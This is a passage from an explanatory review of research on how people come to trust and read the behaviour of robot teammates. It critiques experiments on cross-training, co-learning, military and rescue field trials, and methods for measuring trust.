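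The entropy rate is even further from measuring the handler's skill, because it describes the robot's uncertainty about the human. It may also be an imperfect measure of that uncertainty. The researchers calculated it only over the states in the person's preferred sequence. A badly trained robot that drills at the wrong moment takes the team out of this sequence, which leaves fewer observations to reduce the uncertainty. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore reflect how often the robot interrupted the sequence, rather than how well it had learned to predict the person.

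Trust rose together with the similarity score and with people's belief that the robot understood them. The robot had also become better at doing what they wanted, so their higher trust may have been well calibrated. But no group cross-trained with a robot that then performed badly, so the experiment can't show whether people trusted the robot because it worked well or because they had trained with it. If the training itself raised trust, it could also raise trust in a robot that performs badly.

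It is also unclear whether switching roles was what helped. Cross-training gave the robot richer information, because participants who drilled the screws themselves showed it exactly what to do, whereas a rating only marked one action as good or bad. Cross-training also used a different learning algorithm. A third group that demonstrated the drilling but never watched the robot place screws would have shown how much the demonstrations achieved on their own. The cross-training sessions also lasted slightly longer, though the researchers could not measure the time reliably because participants kept stopping to talk to them.

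Waiting times give the best hint of how well participants could read the robot's behaviour. Some participants waited because they weren't sure what the robot would do next. Others waited because the robot had failed to learn their preference and was doing the wrong thing. The total waiting time therefore combines problems with the person's expectations and problems with the robot's. Some people in the reward group also stood back while the robot moved, which may have been sensible if they couldn't predict its movements.

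### When both partners keep changing

In the drilling experiment, the robot probably did most of the adapting. In co-learning, human and robot both change their behaviour through repeated work together. This makes the robot harder to read, because the habits the handler is trying to learn are changing, partly in response to the handler.

van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx (2021), in *Becoming Team Members*, distinguish co-learning from two neighbouring ideas by how long the changes take and whether they last. Co-adaptation takes seconds to hours and need not survive the session. Co-learning takes hours to weeks, and its results persist and may carry over to other situations. Co-evolution goes on for weeks to years. They also divide co-learning into two stages that alternate. First the partners adapt to each other, often without noticing. Then they communicate about what has changed, which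 helps them to keep what works and use it elsewhere.

Their experiment covered only the first stage. Twenty-four people, working from home over a video call, each teamed up with a simulated robot to free an earthquake victim from a pile of rocks. The robot could lift and break large rocks but had no knowledge of how the pile would fall. The person could lift only small rocks but could see that removing one might drop another on the victim's head. Each team played one level five times and a harder one three times.

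The robot learned by trial and error. In each phase of the task it chose one of three routines: picking up all the rocks, a more passive way of handling large rocks, or breaking them. Its rewards were always negative, with larger penalties for taking longer or hurting the victim. Every routine started with a value of zero, so any routine the robot had tried was rated lower than one it had not. It therefore usually went through all three in the first three runs, and a participant would have seen it behave differently each time.

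Participants' ratings of how fluently the team worked started high, fell in the second and third runs, recovered, and fell again when the harder level began. Their confidence in their own strategy followed nearly the same pattern. Van Zoelen and colleagues think this is because the first routine was the easiest to work with. If so, participants were confident when they had hardly any experience of the robot, and seeing more of what it could do lowered their confidence.

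The researchers could classify 21 participants by how they responded to the robot over the whole session:

- Eight did not adapt. They either concentrated on their own work or kept changing strategy because they paid too much attention to the robot.
- Six learned to alternate between acting and waiting, having apparently understood that the robot might act if they held back.
- Seven actively directed the robot by waiting on top of a rock that they wanted it to pick up or break.

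With the last group, the robot came to choose the passive and breaking routines more often, even before the harder level made them useful. Van Zoelen and colleagues suggest that people who learned how to use a routine made it more successful, which led the robot to repeat it. That is plausible, but a robot that happened to use those routines more often would also have given its partner more chances to discover how to direct it. The groups were small and the researchers did not test the difference statistically.

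Van Zoelen and colleagues had also made five predictions. Only one held up fully, that different people would develop different ways of doing the task. Three held up in part. The fifth, that the robot would settle on a particular sequence of routines for most participants, did not hold up. They conclude that a robot whose task and partner keep changing should not aim to settle on one sequence, and propose that it store patterns of interaction that have worked. This would presumably also help the handler, who could learn to recognise the stored patterns.

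The researchers listed 23 interaction patterns to describe how the teams adapted. Five are stable, such as taking turns to work and wait. The other 18 are sudden changes, and several involve reading the partner's behaviour, such as noticing a cue that the partner has changed strategy or being confused by an unexpected action. A companion study from the same year, *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors*, lists similar moments, including a person losing contact with the robot while absorbed in their own task. These lists show that people try to work out what the robot is doing, but not how often they get it right, because nobody checked the participants' interpretations against what the robot's program was doing.

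### Later work on co-learning

Research on co-learning is growing, but its findings are hard to combine. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) reviewed 77 reports published before January 2024, more than half from the previous few years. It found that researchers use "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" inconsistently and sometimes interchangeably. The tasks include carrying a table and waiting in a virtual restaurant, and one study had a single participant while another had 170. Two studies with the same label may therefore have little in common, and one of them may involve a robot that adapts to a person who hardly changes.

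In *Enhancing Team Performance with Transfer Learning During Real-World Human-Robot Collaborative Learning* (Tsitos and Dagioglou, 2022), 17 people each worked with a learning program to steer a physical robot arm to a target. The person controlled movement in one direction and the program in the other, so neither could reach the target alone. For half of the teams, the program began by borrowing actions from a version that had trained with one of the researchers, who had about ten hours of experience. This halved the training time and made the teamwork feel more fluent.

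This seems to conflict with Nikolaidis and Shah's view that a robot tuned to one person is unlikely to make a good teammate for another, but the tasks probably explain the difference. There are many acceptable ways to drill three screws, and people care which one the robot follows. Steering a dot to a target allows far fewer good approaches, so what the program learned with an expert was useful to almost anyone. A search robot would need to learn both the task and its handler's habits, but it would have to relearn only the habits with each new handler.

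Tsitos and Dagioglou also found that objective performance often did not correlate with what people said about the collaboration. People may not notice that their team is improving, or may feel that it is improving when it isn't. Questionnaires about fluency and trust are therefore a poor substitute for measuring what a team has learned.

Newer experiments have moved towards physical contact and explicit communication. *Enabling Embodied Human-Robot Co-Learning* (Van Zoelen, Veldman-Loopik and colleagues, 2024) sets out requirements and a method for embodied co-learning and tests them on handing over an object. *Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams* (van den Bosch and van Zoelen, 2025) returns to simulated search and rescue to test interaction sequences designed to get human and robot to share what they have learned. This sharing is the second stage of co-learning, which the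 earthquake experiment left out.

Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI*, studied how a person and a computer agent can arrive at shared names for things that each sees only in part. The problem is familiar from the doorway, where the robot may sense gas that the handler cannot, while the handler knows things about the building that the robot does not. In the experiment, 69 people took turns with an agent at proposing names for objects. The main version of the agent accepted a proposed name with the probability

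min(1, P(category | proposed name) / P(category | current name)),

where the category is the agent's own view of what kind of object it is. If the proposed name fits that view at least as well as the current one, the agent always accepts it. If it fits half as well, the agent accepts it half the time.

The pairs became better at sorting the objects, and their names matched the combined evidence of both partners more closely than those of an agent that learned only from its own observations. People and machines can evidently build up shared signs from partial information. However, the difference between the agent that chose which names to accept and one that accepted every name was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that the machine needs to be selective. It also involved no robot, and a proposed name is much easier to notice than a slight change in how a machine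 moves.

### Do people trust a robot they have taught?

A handler could also teach the robot deliberately. Yurkovich, a US Marine Corps officer, argued in his 2020 Naval Postgraduate School thesis that this might solve a problem with trust in military robots. Robots' behaviour becomes harder to understand as they become more autonomous, and infantry units can't train with them every day because they are expensive and need maintenance. He expected this to lead to mistrust of machines that could be useful. He proposed letting Marines train the robot's software in a video game and then loading it into the real robot. Government Executive's *Soldiers Don’t Trust Robot Battle Buddies. Can Virtual Training Fix That?* describes his plan to carry the software between the game and the robot on a removable device.

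There are two arguments that training with a robot should increase trust in it. One is that a Marine who has shaped the robot's behaviour will have a better mental model of it, and will trust it because they can predict what it will do. The other is the "IKEA effect", people's tendency to value something more because they helped to make it. Trust based on prediction should fall when the robot does something odd, but pride in their own work might make a handler more inclined to excuse it.

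Yurkovich, McGuire and colleagues (2020), in *This is my robot*, tested the idea on 40 infantry Marines at Camp Lejeune. All 40 played a game in which they drove a small ground robot. One group believed they were training its software. The other group played to learn what the robot could do, and the researchers told these Marines a leading Silicon Valley firm had written its code. Each Marine then worked on a counting task while the real robot scouted a courtyard and cleared a building. A nearby screen showed the robot's camera view.

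The robot did not actually learn anything. The experiment used simulated autonomy, in which a hidden operator controls a robot that participants believe is autonomous. The operator watched how Marines in the training group played and imitated their habits, but followed a fixed script for the others.

The training group did not trust the robot more. Its average rating was 4.79 out of 7, compared with 4.96 in the other group, and the difference was not significant. Both groups glanced at the robot about 37 times on average. Before the live task, 12 of the 19 Marines in the training group chose autonomous mode over remote control, compared with 9 of the 21 in the other group, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.167). The only clear difference was in the game, where Marines who thought they were training the robot spent about 28% longer on identical tasks.

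Yurkovich and colleagues take the extra time as a sign that Marines may value a robot they have trained. But the Marines may simply have played more carefully because they thought the robot would copy them. Either way, the extra time doesn't show whether they understood the robot better, and nobody asked them to predict what it would do.

The experiment was also not a very fair test of the original argument. Bad weather cut it short, leaving fewer participants than planned. Marines who chose remote control were told that it was not working, which may have lowered their opinion of the whole system. The mention of Silicon Valley may have raised trust in the other group. Most importantly, the Marines in the training group could not see what their robot had supposedly learned before it went into the courtyard, so they had little basis for trusting it, however much effort they had put into training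 it. The researchers had wanted to include a playback but lacked the resources.

The paper cites a 2020 experiment by Gutzwiller and Reeder in which people trusted software behaviours more after helping to develop them. Participants repeatedly watched several candidate behaviours and selected one for further development, so their greater trust could have come from seeing a lot of the behaviour or from helping to shape it. The experiment did not examine whether the trust carried over to a physical robot.

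### Learning from varied examples

To teach a robot well, a person needs to know what it already does. In 2022, Booth, Sharma and colleagues, in *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning*, reviewed 35 works on people teaching robots and found that researchers had mostly neglected this. They tended to treat the human as an oracle who could judge the robot's behaviour perfectly at any time. A person will give a robot poor feedback if they expect it to learn something its body can't do, or if they don't realise it is progressing in an unexpected way.

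Booth and colleagues use two theories from research on human learning. The first, analogical transfer, holds that people understand an unfamiliar thing by comparing it with a familiar one. The comparison can mislead them, as when people expect a delivery robot that looks like a car to move like one, but its wheels also let it slide sideways. The theory also suggests that people see differences more easily when examples appear side by side and match in most other respects. In one of the reviewed studies, participants had to rank a robot's movements after watching them one at a time, and the study's researchers acknowledged that having to remember the movements made this harder.

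The second theory, variation theory, says that people learn which features of something matter by seeing some features change while others stay the same. It recommends four steps in a fixed order, which for the robot at the doorway might look like this:

| Step | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Nothing | The robot stops for gas at the same doorway several times |
| Contrast | Only the feature to be learned | At that doorway, it stops once for gas and once for a lost signal |
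| Generalisation | Everything except that feature | It stops for gas at different doors, in different light and on different floors |
| Fusion | Everything | It stops for various reasons in various places |

Ordinary experience mostly provides the last step, and sometimes the first. A handler on a real search meets different causes and different places at once, so can't easily tell whether a stop looked unusual because of the gas or the gravel. None of the 35 works followed the whole sequence. Contrast is especially rare when the aim is to familiarise people with a robot, because it means showing them what the robot does not do or how it behaves when it fails. In the MIT News article *How to help humans understand robots*, Booth calls this counterintuitive but necessary.

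Getting the amount of variation right is difficult. One study in the review found that people based their view of a robot's abilities on the first things they saw it do. Too much variation in these examples confused people about what the robot could do, while too little led them to overestimate or underestimate it. Another study found that people corrected a robot's movements more effectively when the robot changed only one feature at a time. Its designers meant this to help the robot learn, but Booth and colleagues think it should help the person for the same reason.

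Contrast can only help, though, if the handler can see a difference, and a robot that stops silently because of gas looks just like one that stops because it has lost its signal. Booth and colleagues mention earlier work by Kwon and others, who noted that robots typically just stop when they fail. Kwon's team designed movements that imitate a successful attempt, so that an observer can see what the robot was trying to do.

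In *Varying How We Teach*, Horter, Glassman and colleagues (2023) tested whether contrast helps people predict how a robot arm will move. They chose an awkward style of movement in which the arm turns one joint at a time, starting at the wrist. Participants saw three videos of the arm moving between the same two positions and had to pick the one in this style. The other two showed a natural, humanlike movement and one that started at the shoulder.

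The 18 people who had no training were right 2% of the time, below the 33% they would have scored by guessing, because they nearly always picked the natural movement. Another 19 first watched 14 examples of the correct style and scored 52.4%. A third group of 21 saw only seven examples, but each appeared beside the shoulder-first version with a label showing which was correct. They scored 70.2%. The difference between the two trained groups was not statistically significant overall (p = 0.08). It was larger when the arm started or finished in a new position, where the group that saw labelled pairs scored 72.4% and the other trained group scored 50.0% (p = 0.01).

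This is more direct evidence about reading a robot's behaviour than anything in the cross-training or co-learning experiments, because people made predictions and the researchers scored them. It suggests that half as many examples of the right behaviour can teach more if people also see the wrong one. The result is less secure than it looks, because the contrast group had practised rejecting one of the wrong answers used in the test, and the other group had never seen it. The analysis of new positions also seems to count each participant twice, once for new starting points and once for new end points, which would overstate the certainty of the result. The experiment also only tested whether people could recognise a style of movement from videos. Telling why a robot has stopped may be harder, since the differences can be smaller and the cause is out of sight.

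People who learn from examples also need to know when they are wrong. *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025) tested such feedback in an experiment in which 150 people taught a virtual robot to solve a puzzle. At every step, the teachers stated what they were trying to convey, and after every fifth step the robot filled in a grid to show what it had learned. The researchers could then compare the intended lesson with the robot's behaviour and test whether feedback based on the teacher's intention helped teachers better understand how to teach the robot.

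*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 74 studies in which people received advice from AI systems. An earlier analysis of the same studies had found that, on average, a person and an AI together did no better than whichever of them was better alone. But most of the studies lacked features that would have helped people learn, such as telling them how their decisions had turned out. The average may therefore be poor because people had no chance to find out when the AI was right. The re-analysis could not prove this, because it compared existing studies instead of giving feedback to some people and withholding it from others.

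## What has happened when soldiers and rescuers trained with robots?

The experiments on cross-training and co-learning mostly took place in a single session, at a workbench or on a screen. Soldiers and rescuers work with robots on rough ground, some for years. RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a report for the US Army, points out that soldiers in the best small units can recognise each other in the dark by outline and gait. A handler who knew a robot that well might be able to tell from how it slowed down that it had found something. Field studies provide a fair amount of evidence about whether people come to trust their robots, but much less about whether they can read their behaviour.

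### Cadets and a robot dog at West Point

Heidi Segars and Ericka Rovira, writing for the Modern War Institute, describe a study in which researchers brought Spot, the four-legged robot from the online clips of robot body language, to summer field training at the US Military Academy. About three-quarters of the 357 cadets in the study had never used a robot in military training. The researchers had only a couple of minutes to explain Spot's features, and they gave little direction because they wanted to see what the cadets would choose to do with it. The cadets could give Spot orders in ordinary speech, keep it in reserve or ignore it.

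Some of the cadets carried out a raid, a quick strike on a group of buildings. They were sceptical of the robot at first, and some platoons never gave it an order. Most of the cadets didn't trust it enough to use it until the raid was nearly over. But many eventually sent it ahead to scout, then had it lead the way in and climb the stairs to check upper rooms.

Other cadets had to attack an enemy vehicle after a long hike through thick woodland. Some were keen on the robot at first, but the cadets eventually abandoned it because it was noisy enough to give away their position, struggled with the terrain and walked more slowly than they did.

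Segars and Rovira conclude that the cadets had trouble building trust in the robot during the raid and maintaining that trust during the attack. But the cadets may have judged the robot about right both times. Its all-round camera is good for looking at a building from a safe distance, but it is a liability on a stealthy march because it is loud and can't keep up. The exercises can't show which explanation is right, because the two missions differed in task, terrain and length. The cadets also chose how much to use the robot, so those who saw most of what it could do were probably those who already thought it worth trying.

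One cadet said that during the raid Spot had prevented a casualty by passing through an area with a trip mine. Segars and Rovira present this as an example of the robot detecting danger, but the cadet's words also fit a robot that ran into the mine without detecting it, before anyone else did. The platoon is better off either way, but a cadet who concluded that Spot could detect mines might follow it into a minefield.

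The autonomy in these exercises was simulated. Spot can walk between set points by itself, but during the missions a researcher drove it by remote control and carried out the cadets' spoken orders as if the robot had understood them. This made the robot more dependable in an exercise that counted towards the cadets' grades. It also means that cadets who tried to work out why Spot had hesitated, including one who compared it to a skittish dog, were partly interpreting the researcher's driving. If Spot hesitated because the researcher was being careful with an expensive machine, the hesitation reveals little about how an autonomous Spot would behave in the same thicket.

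The project's measured results come from questionnaires. Among 55 cadets who answered them after an exercise with the robot, those who trusted it more tended to find it more likeable (correlation 0.50), more intelligent (0.36) and safer (0.32). Trust was not significantly related to how humanlike or alive the robot seemed. The cadets gave all these opinions at the same time, so it is unclear whether liking the robot led to trust or the reverse. Rating the robot as intelligent also doesn't show that a cadet could tell what it had noticed.

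*The Influence of Operator Trust on Human-Robot Interaction Within Teams* (2024) seems to draw on the same project. It found that people who trusted Spot's operator also tended to trust and rely on the robot more, and to be more willing to use it again. If these were the same cadets, at least some of them knew that someone was operating the robot, and some of the trust they reported in it may have been trust in the operator.

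### Two handlers with a hundred missions each

The cadets had one exercise to get to know their robot. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, studied two operators who had each taken part in about 100 missions with their robots over two years or more. The two men are about as close to experienced handlers as the participants in any robot study get, although they directed three or four robots at a time.

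Both belonged to an Australian team in the Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Teams sent robots into tunnels, caves and underground urban sites to find objects such as ropes, drills and mannequins representing survivors. The Australian team tied for the top score at the 2021 final and came second on a tie-break. Its robots explored on their own and divided the work among themselves. The handler could leave them to do this, mark an area as a priority, give a robot a destination or drive it with a joystick.

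The study covers 16 missions. Four were hour-long cave runs from an earlier event, which the researchers analysed from the logs. In these runs, the handlers drove a robot directly for less than 4% of the time. The other 12 were half-hour missions on an outdoor course in Brisbane. The handler could intervene at will in six of them, but in the other six he could only confirm or reject the objects the robots reported. Each handler first did a course with the freedom to intervene, then repeated it without that freedom.

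Teams with a handler in charge found 90 of the 96 objects, while the robots alone found 81. The paper's lists for individual missions add up to 79, so the 81 probably includes two objects found after time ran out. Most of the difference between teams with and without a handler comes from one pair of missions in which an extra obstacle had narrowed a passage. The robots alone got stuck there and found only seven objects, while a team whose handler helped it through found 14. On the easiest course, the robots did about as well alone as with a handler.

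In interviews after each mission, the handlers said they had gradually stopped managing the robots closely and come to trust them to work alone. Watching the robots on a course that the handlers had just completed themselves sped this up. One handler said he had learned to "just leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason" to step in. He thought stepping in would have saved only a little time.

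They had also seen interventions do harm. In a separate cave run, the handlers lost confidence in the robots and took over, which made the robots roll over and damaged the hardware. But in one of the Brisbane missions, a handler who wasn't allowed to intervene watched a Spot walk into some grass and fall. He said he would have moved it away if the rules had let him. Neither always taking over nor always leaving the robots alone works, so a handler has to be able to tell a robot that is about to fall from one that only looks as if it is.

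The decision to intervene did not always depend on the robots. One handler admitted that he had felt more inclined to intervene on a day when he was in a worse mood, though he wasn't sure whether the mood or a harder course was the reason.

It is hard to say how much of the growth in trust came from familiarity. One handler said the robots' software had improved a lot in the previous six to twelve months, so he may have trusted them more because they were better. In Brisbane, a safety observer followed each robot with an emergency stop, and a handler said this let him pass the worry on to someone else. Both men belonged to the team that had developed the system. The evidence for their trust comes from interviews, since the researchers didn't measure it with a scale.

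The interviews are more informative about how well handlers read the robots' behaviour. One handler, who had about 100 missions behind him and had just run the same course, said after watching a mission that he had predicted wrongly. He had expected the robots' choice of paths to leave them too little time to cover the course, but they covered it quickly. He also said that when a robot had a motor fault, he had no way of knowing until he got round to checking on it and saw that it hadn't moved.

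Robinson and colleagues conclude that the handlers sometimes couldn't tell what the robots intended, but their example doesn't show this very well. In it, a handler explains that the robots get stuck outdoors because they detect huge "frontiers", the boundaries between mapped and unmapped space, and treat them as areas they have to explore. He may be wrong about the cause, but he sounds like someone who has a good mental model of the robot and is annoyed by what it does.

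One of the handlers suggested that new operators first watch the robots work alone, to see what they can do and build confidence in them. This is an easy way to give newcomers experience of the robots, and it removes the temptation to take over with the joystick. But nobody tested the idea on a new operator, and its effect would depend on what the newcomer saw. In the final Brisbane mission the robots found all 16 objects, so a newcomer who watched only that mission would learn that they are best left alone, and would probably gain trust in them without getting any better at reading them. Watching the robots get stuck in the narrow passage would teach a newcomer when they need help.

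### Teams that had only just met

Firefighters may have to search a building with robots they have never seen before. In December 2023, Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues recreated this situation in a former department store in Bristol (*Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, 2024). They recruited 20 members of the public, mostly on the spot, along with a police officer and a firefighter. Fifteen of the 22 had no experience with robots and the rest had little.

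Each participant played a firefighter checking a building for gas leaks with two small wheeled rovers, one with a red flag and one with a blue. They scanned codes that represented gas valves. At half of the codes they had to call a robot over and wait while it pointed its camera at the damaged pipe. Hidden experimenters drove the rovers, and no participant said they suspected it.

For half of the participants, the robots stopped answering calls for three minutes. They saw a warning on their tablets about a possible communications problem, and each time they then called a robot, they were told it was unavailable. Meanwhile, the robots carried on with their own search.

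Afterwards, these participants rated their trust at 60.5% on average, while those whose robots had always answered rated it at 81.1%, a significant difference. *Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Webb, Milivojevic and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same experiment and reports that the participants who experienced the outage had started at 73.3%, but their fall in trust was not statistically significant. The outage therefore left people less trusting than uninterrupted teamwork did, but with 11 people in each group, it is less certain that the outage lowered the trust they already had.

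The participants' tablets had told them the likely cause of the silence, and some did blame a signal fault. Others thought the robots must be doing something more important, or were being rude or selfish. One participant reasonably suspected at first that the signal had failed or the robot was busy with another task, but began to doubt the robot's integrity after three or four unanswered calls. The later calls should not have changed the participant's mind so much, because a single lost connection would leave all of them unanswered.

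Some participants also overestimated the differences between the robots. The two rovers had identical hardware and moved at about the same speed, but one person thought the blue one was going at almost half the speed of the red one. Another thought the blue one was moving in a way that didn't help the mission.

Trust partly recovered when the robots began to respond again. One participant said they would go back to "like half trust", since they now knew the robot could cut out for a long time. That seems reasonable given what they had seen. Others said they could trust the robots again if they understood what had gone wrong.

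Webb and colleagues also looked for signs of trust in how people moved. Whenever a robot was within two metres, they compared its changes of speed with the participant's using cross-approximate entropy, a statistic that rises as two patterns become less alike. Among people who experienced the outage, those whose movements fell further out of step with the blue robot's lost more trust (correlation −0.65, p = 0.04). There was no significant relation for the red robot, or for either robot in the other group. Only one of the four results was significant, and it came from ten people, so the evidence is weak. Even if it holds up, it wouldn't show that people who move in step with a robot know what it is doing.

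The Subterranean Challenge handlers had a better idea than the Bristol participants of what might cause a robot's behaviour. One handler described failed radio relays as an ordinary reason for missing data or a robot that can't go somewhere, whereas some newcomers interpreted a similar silence as selfishness. The handlers were engineers as well as veterans of many missions, so practice may not fully explain the difference. Knowing the likely causes also didn't help the handler whose robot had a motor fault, because the robot gave him no sign of which one applied.

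### Army crews and robotic vehicles

Training with a robot doesn't always lead to trust. In 2020, soldiers at Fort Carson in Colorado tried out armed robotic vehicles, which they controlled from inside a crewed vehicle. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports that the crews trained first in simulation and then on the real vehicles. Four crews then took part in live firing. Three scored at least 600 out of 700 points, and the least experienced crew scored 299.

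The soldiers' opinions of the vehicles were much worse than the scores. They rated them from 1 to 7, with 4 as the neutral point:

| Rating of the robotic vehicle | Operators | Gunners |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 2.14 | 3.50 |
| Safe | 1.86 | 3.67 |
| Trustworthy | 1.57 | 3.50 |
| Autonomous capability | 1.43 | 2.00 |

Brewer and colleagues found that the soldiers did many tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the new technology, even with substantial training. The crews may have done well by avoiding the autonomy, so their firing scores are weak evidence that it worked.

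Low trust may have been the right response. The vehicles were early prototypes with technical faults and a speed limit in autonomous mode, and when something failed, they didn't make the cause clear. More practice with a machine like that could easily make a soldier trust it less. The gunners' low ratings of the autonomous driving are harder to explain, because the gunners never used it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that they may have picked up their low opinion from the operators. If so, a soldier's trust in a robot can depend on a crewmate's experience as well as their own.

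Official accounts of such trials can sound much more positive. In Defense News' *Heavy robotic combat vehicles put to test in the Colorado mountains* (2020), Brigadier General Ross Coffman called the Fort Carson experiment "100 percent successful". He explained that its purpose was to learn and that not all of the technology had worked, so he wasn't contradicting the soldiers. The two accounts of the 2020 experiment in which Marines believed they were training a robot's software are harder to reconcile. A U.S. Marine Corps article quotes research associate Christian Fitzpatrick as concluding that Marines would trust an uncrewed system more if they were involved in its development from the start. But in the experiment, the Marines who thought they had trained the robot trusted it no more than the others did.

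The Army's newer exercises use more capable machines, but most of their published results don't concern trust or how well soldiers read the machines' behaviour. In autumn 2026, Military Times described an Army Research Laboratory study in which 13 soldiers spent two weeks in a simulation. They operated a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft and a shared set of small drones against an enemy force that other people controlled. The soldiers adapted quickly and developed effective ways of coordinating, and they rated their workload as stable even as the missions became more complex. The article reports no results on trust or whether the soldiers understood what the vehicles were doing.

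Neither coordination nor workload, the two reported measures, directly measures trust or the ability to read a robot's behaviour. Soldiers may coordinate well because they can read their vehicles, but a good map display or better teamwork among the soldiers themselves could have the same effect. Workload could stay stable because soldiers understand the robot and have less to work out, or because they have stopped checking it. Military Times also mentions a second study from the laboratory, on autonomous reconnaissance, which listed trust between soldiers and robots, and shared understanding, among the subjects that still need research.

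It is also uncertain how much a simulation can show about behaviour in the field. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), an Army-supported study, compares the two directly. Soldiers at Fort Bragg recently flew small drones in a trial of ways to breach obstacles and gave feedback on the equipment, but the Military Times article about the trial includes no trust ratings.

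Between May and October 2025, Army Reserve researchers contacted every unit that had received the SMET, a robotic vehicle that carries soldiers' equipment. According to DVIDS's *Army Reserve Researchers Conduct Comprehensive Study to Shape Next Generation Robotic Mule*, they collected 80 responses about how soldiers used the vehicle, what they valued in it and what they wanted improved. They also sorted the units by their experience with it, which would have been a good basis for comparing experienced and inexperienced handlers. However, the published summary mentions no questions about trust or about understanding the vehicle's behaviour.

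Reading a robot's behaviour will matter more as people supervise these machines instead of driving them. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes a DARPA test at Fort Knox in October 2026, in which four ground vehicles moved, searched and detected simulated targets by themselves. A human operator had to approve any shot, a safeguard that depends on the operator's ability to tell a real detection from a mistaken one. DARPA planned further tests with serving soldiers for December.

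The Army Research Laboratory is working on part of this problem. The U.S. Army's *Army advances research in robotics, AI and autonomy* (2025) describes tools that line up a robot's video, position and other data so that soldiers can find out when it deviated and why. The dog handler who screened 500 cars almost never got that kind of feedback. The article also says that the laboratory's robots can now understand and answer ordinary language, an ability the West Point researchers had to fake.

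### Did anyone check the readings?

None of the exercises and experiments with published results scored people's interpretations against what the robot had detected, what it was trying to do or why it had failed. The closest evidence is the Subterranean Challenge handler's admission that his prediction had been wrong. The researchers did not collect predictions in advance, so their results don't show how often the handlers were right. They could have tested the handlers' interpretations fairly easily, at least for the cave runs, because the logs recorded each robot's state. A researcher could pause a replay when a robot stopped, ask the handler why it had stopped, and check the answer against the log.

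Such a test would have been less useful at West Point, where a movement might have come from a researcher's passing decision that nobody wrote down. In Bristol, the cause of the silence was decided in advance. It was the signal, so participants who blamed selfishness were wrong. Milivojevic and colleagues used participants' explanations to study trust and did not count how many were correct.

*Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025) compares three ways of training people, using a simulated search task in which they supervise two self-driving vehicles on rough ground. It measures their performance and their awareness of the situation. In some places a vehicle needs no help, in others taking over only saves time, and in others the person has to step in. Researchers can therefore count it as a mistake when someone takes over a vehicle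 that needs no help or leaves a stuck one alone. They would still have to find out whether the person misread the vehicle, didn't trust it or was looking at the other one.

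## How can trust be measured separately from skill in reading the robot?

To find out whether training changes a handler's trust, their reading of the robot or both, researchers need a separate score for each. Most existing methods measure only trust. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts them into three groups, based on what people report, what they do and how their bodies respond. Scores from all three can also reflect other things, including how well the handler reads the robot or thinks they do.

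### Questionnaires

The simplest method is to ask people. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), a systematic review, found that 26.5% of the studies it covered used questions written for that particular study, such as "How trustworthy did the robot appear to you?" Only 20.6% used validated scales, and 23.5% combined several kinds of measure. This makes results hard to compare, because two studies that both report "trust" may have measured different things.

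Validated scales also differ in what they measure. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) used two. One mainly covers performance, with questions such as what percentage of the time the robot was reliable. The other mainly covers how the interaction felt, such as whether the way the robot moved made the person uneasy. A handler whose robot lurches but always finds the gas could score high on the first and low on the second. People fill in both scales afterwards, so neither is likely to detect a drop in trust that began when the robot stopped and lasted only a minute.

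Some questionnaires mix trust with the handler's sense of being able to read the robot. Two of the five questions in the Muir questionnaire, which *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reprints, are about how far the robot's behaviour can be predicted from moment to moment and how similarly it responds to similar circumstances. A handler who feels able to predict the robot therefore gets a higher trust score, even if the predictions are wrong. If a researcher uses this scale and finds that people who feel they can predict the robot also trust it more, part of the correlation comes from including predictability in both measures.

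*Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that many questionnaires also mix trust as an attitude with trust as an intention. For example, "I would send this robot in alone" is an intention, and a handler's answer may depend on whether anyone else is available to send.

Trust ratings can also rise before a person has had a chance to read the robot. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) recruited 112 people online and showed them real test results for robots doing household tasks. Participants reported more trust and confidence in robots with higher stated success rates. So a handler who hears that a robot finds gas 95% of the time may trust it, and may be right to, without knowing how it behaves when it finds gas.

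### Interventions, monitoring and delegation

Behavioural measures of trust don't require asking the handler questions. The review *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* describes the assumption behind them, which is that people who trust a system are more likely to follow its advice, watch it less closely and let it make decisions. Logs can record these behaviours without interrupting the handler.

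People's behaviour often doesn't match the trust they report. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed research on automation and found that people who trusted it more did not necessarily depend on it more, with a quite low average correlation. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites one study that found a strong relationship between trust and dependence, and others in which they diverged.

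Interventions are particularly hard to interpret. Suppose a robot is about to tip over on a kerb and its handler does nothing. The handler may have seen the danger and trusted the robot to recover, or may have misread the robot and missed the danger. The log looks the same in both cases. A handler may also hold back because taking over is slow or against orders.

Monitoring has similar problems. Handlers may look at the robot less because they trust it, but also because they are busy. Rindfuss and colleagues, who used clicks as well as body sensors to estimate trust in a simulated satellite system, acknowledge that measures of how people divide their attention cannot be separated from workload. (Whether trust itself makes handlers less attentive is a further question, and *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* pools earlier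 studies to examine it.)

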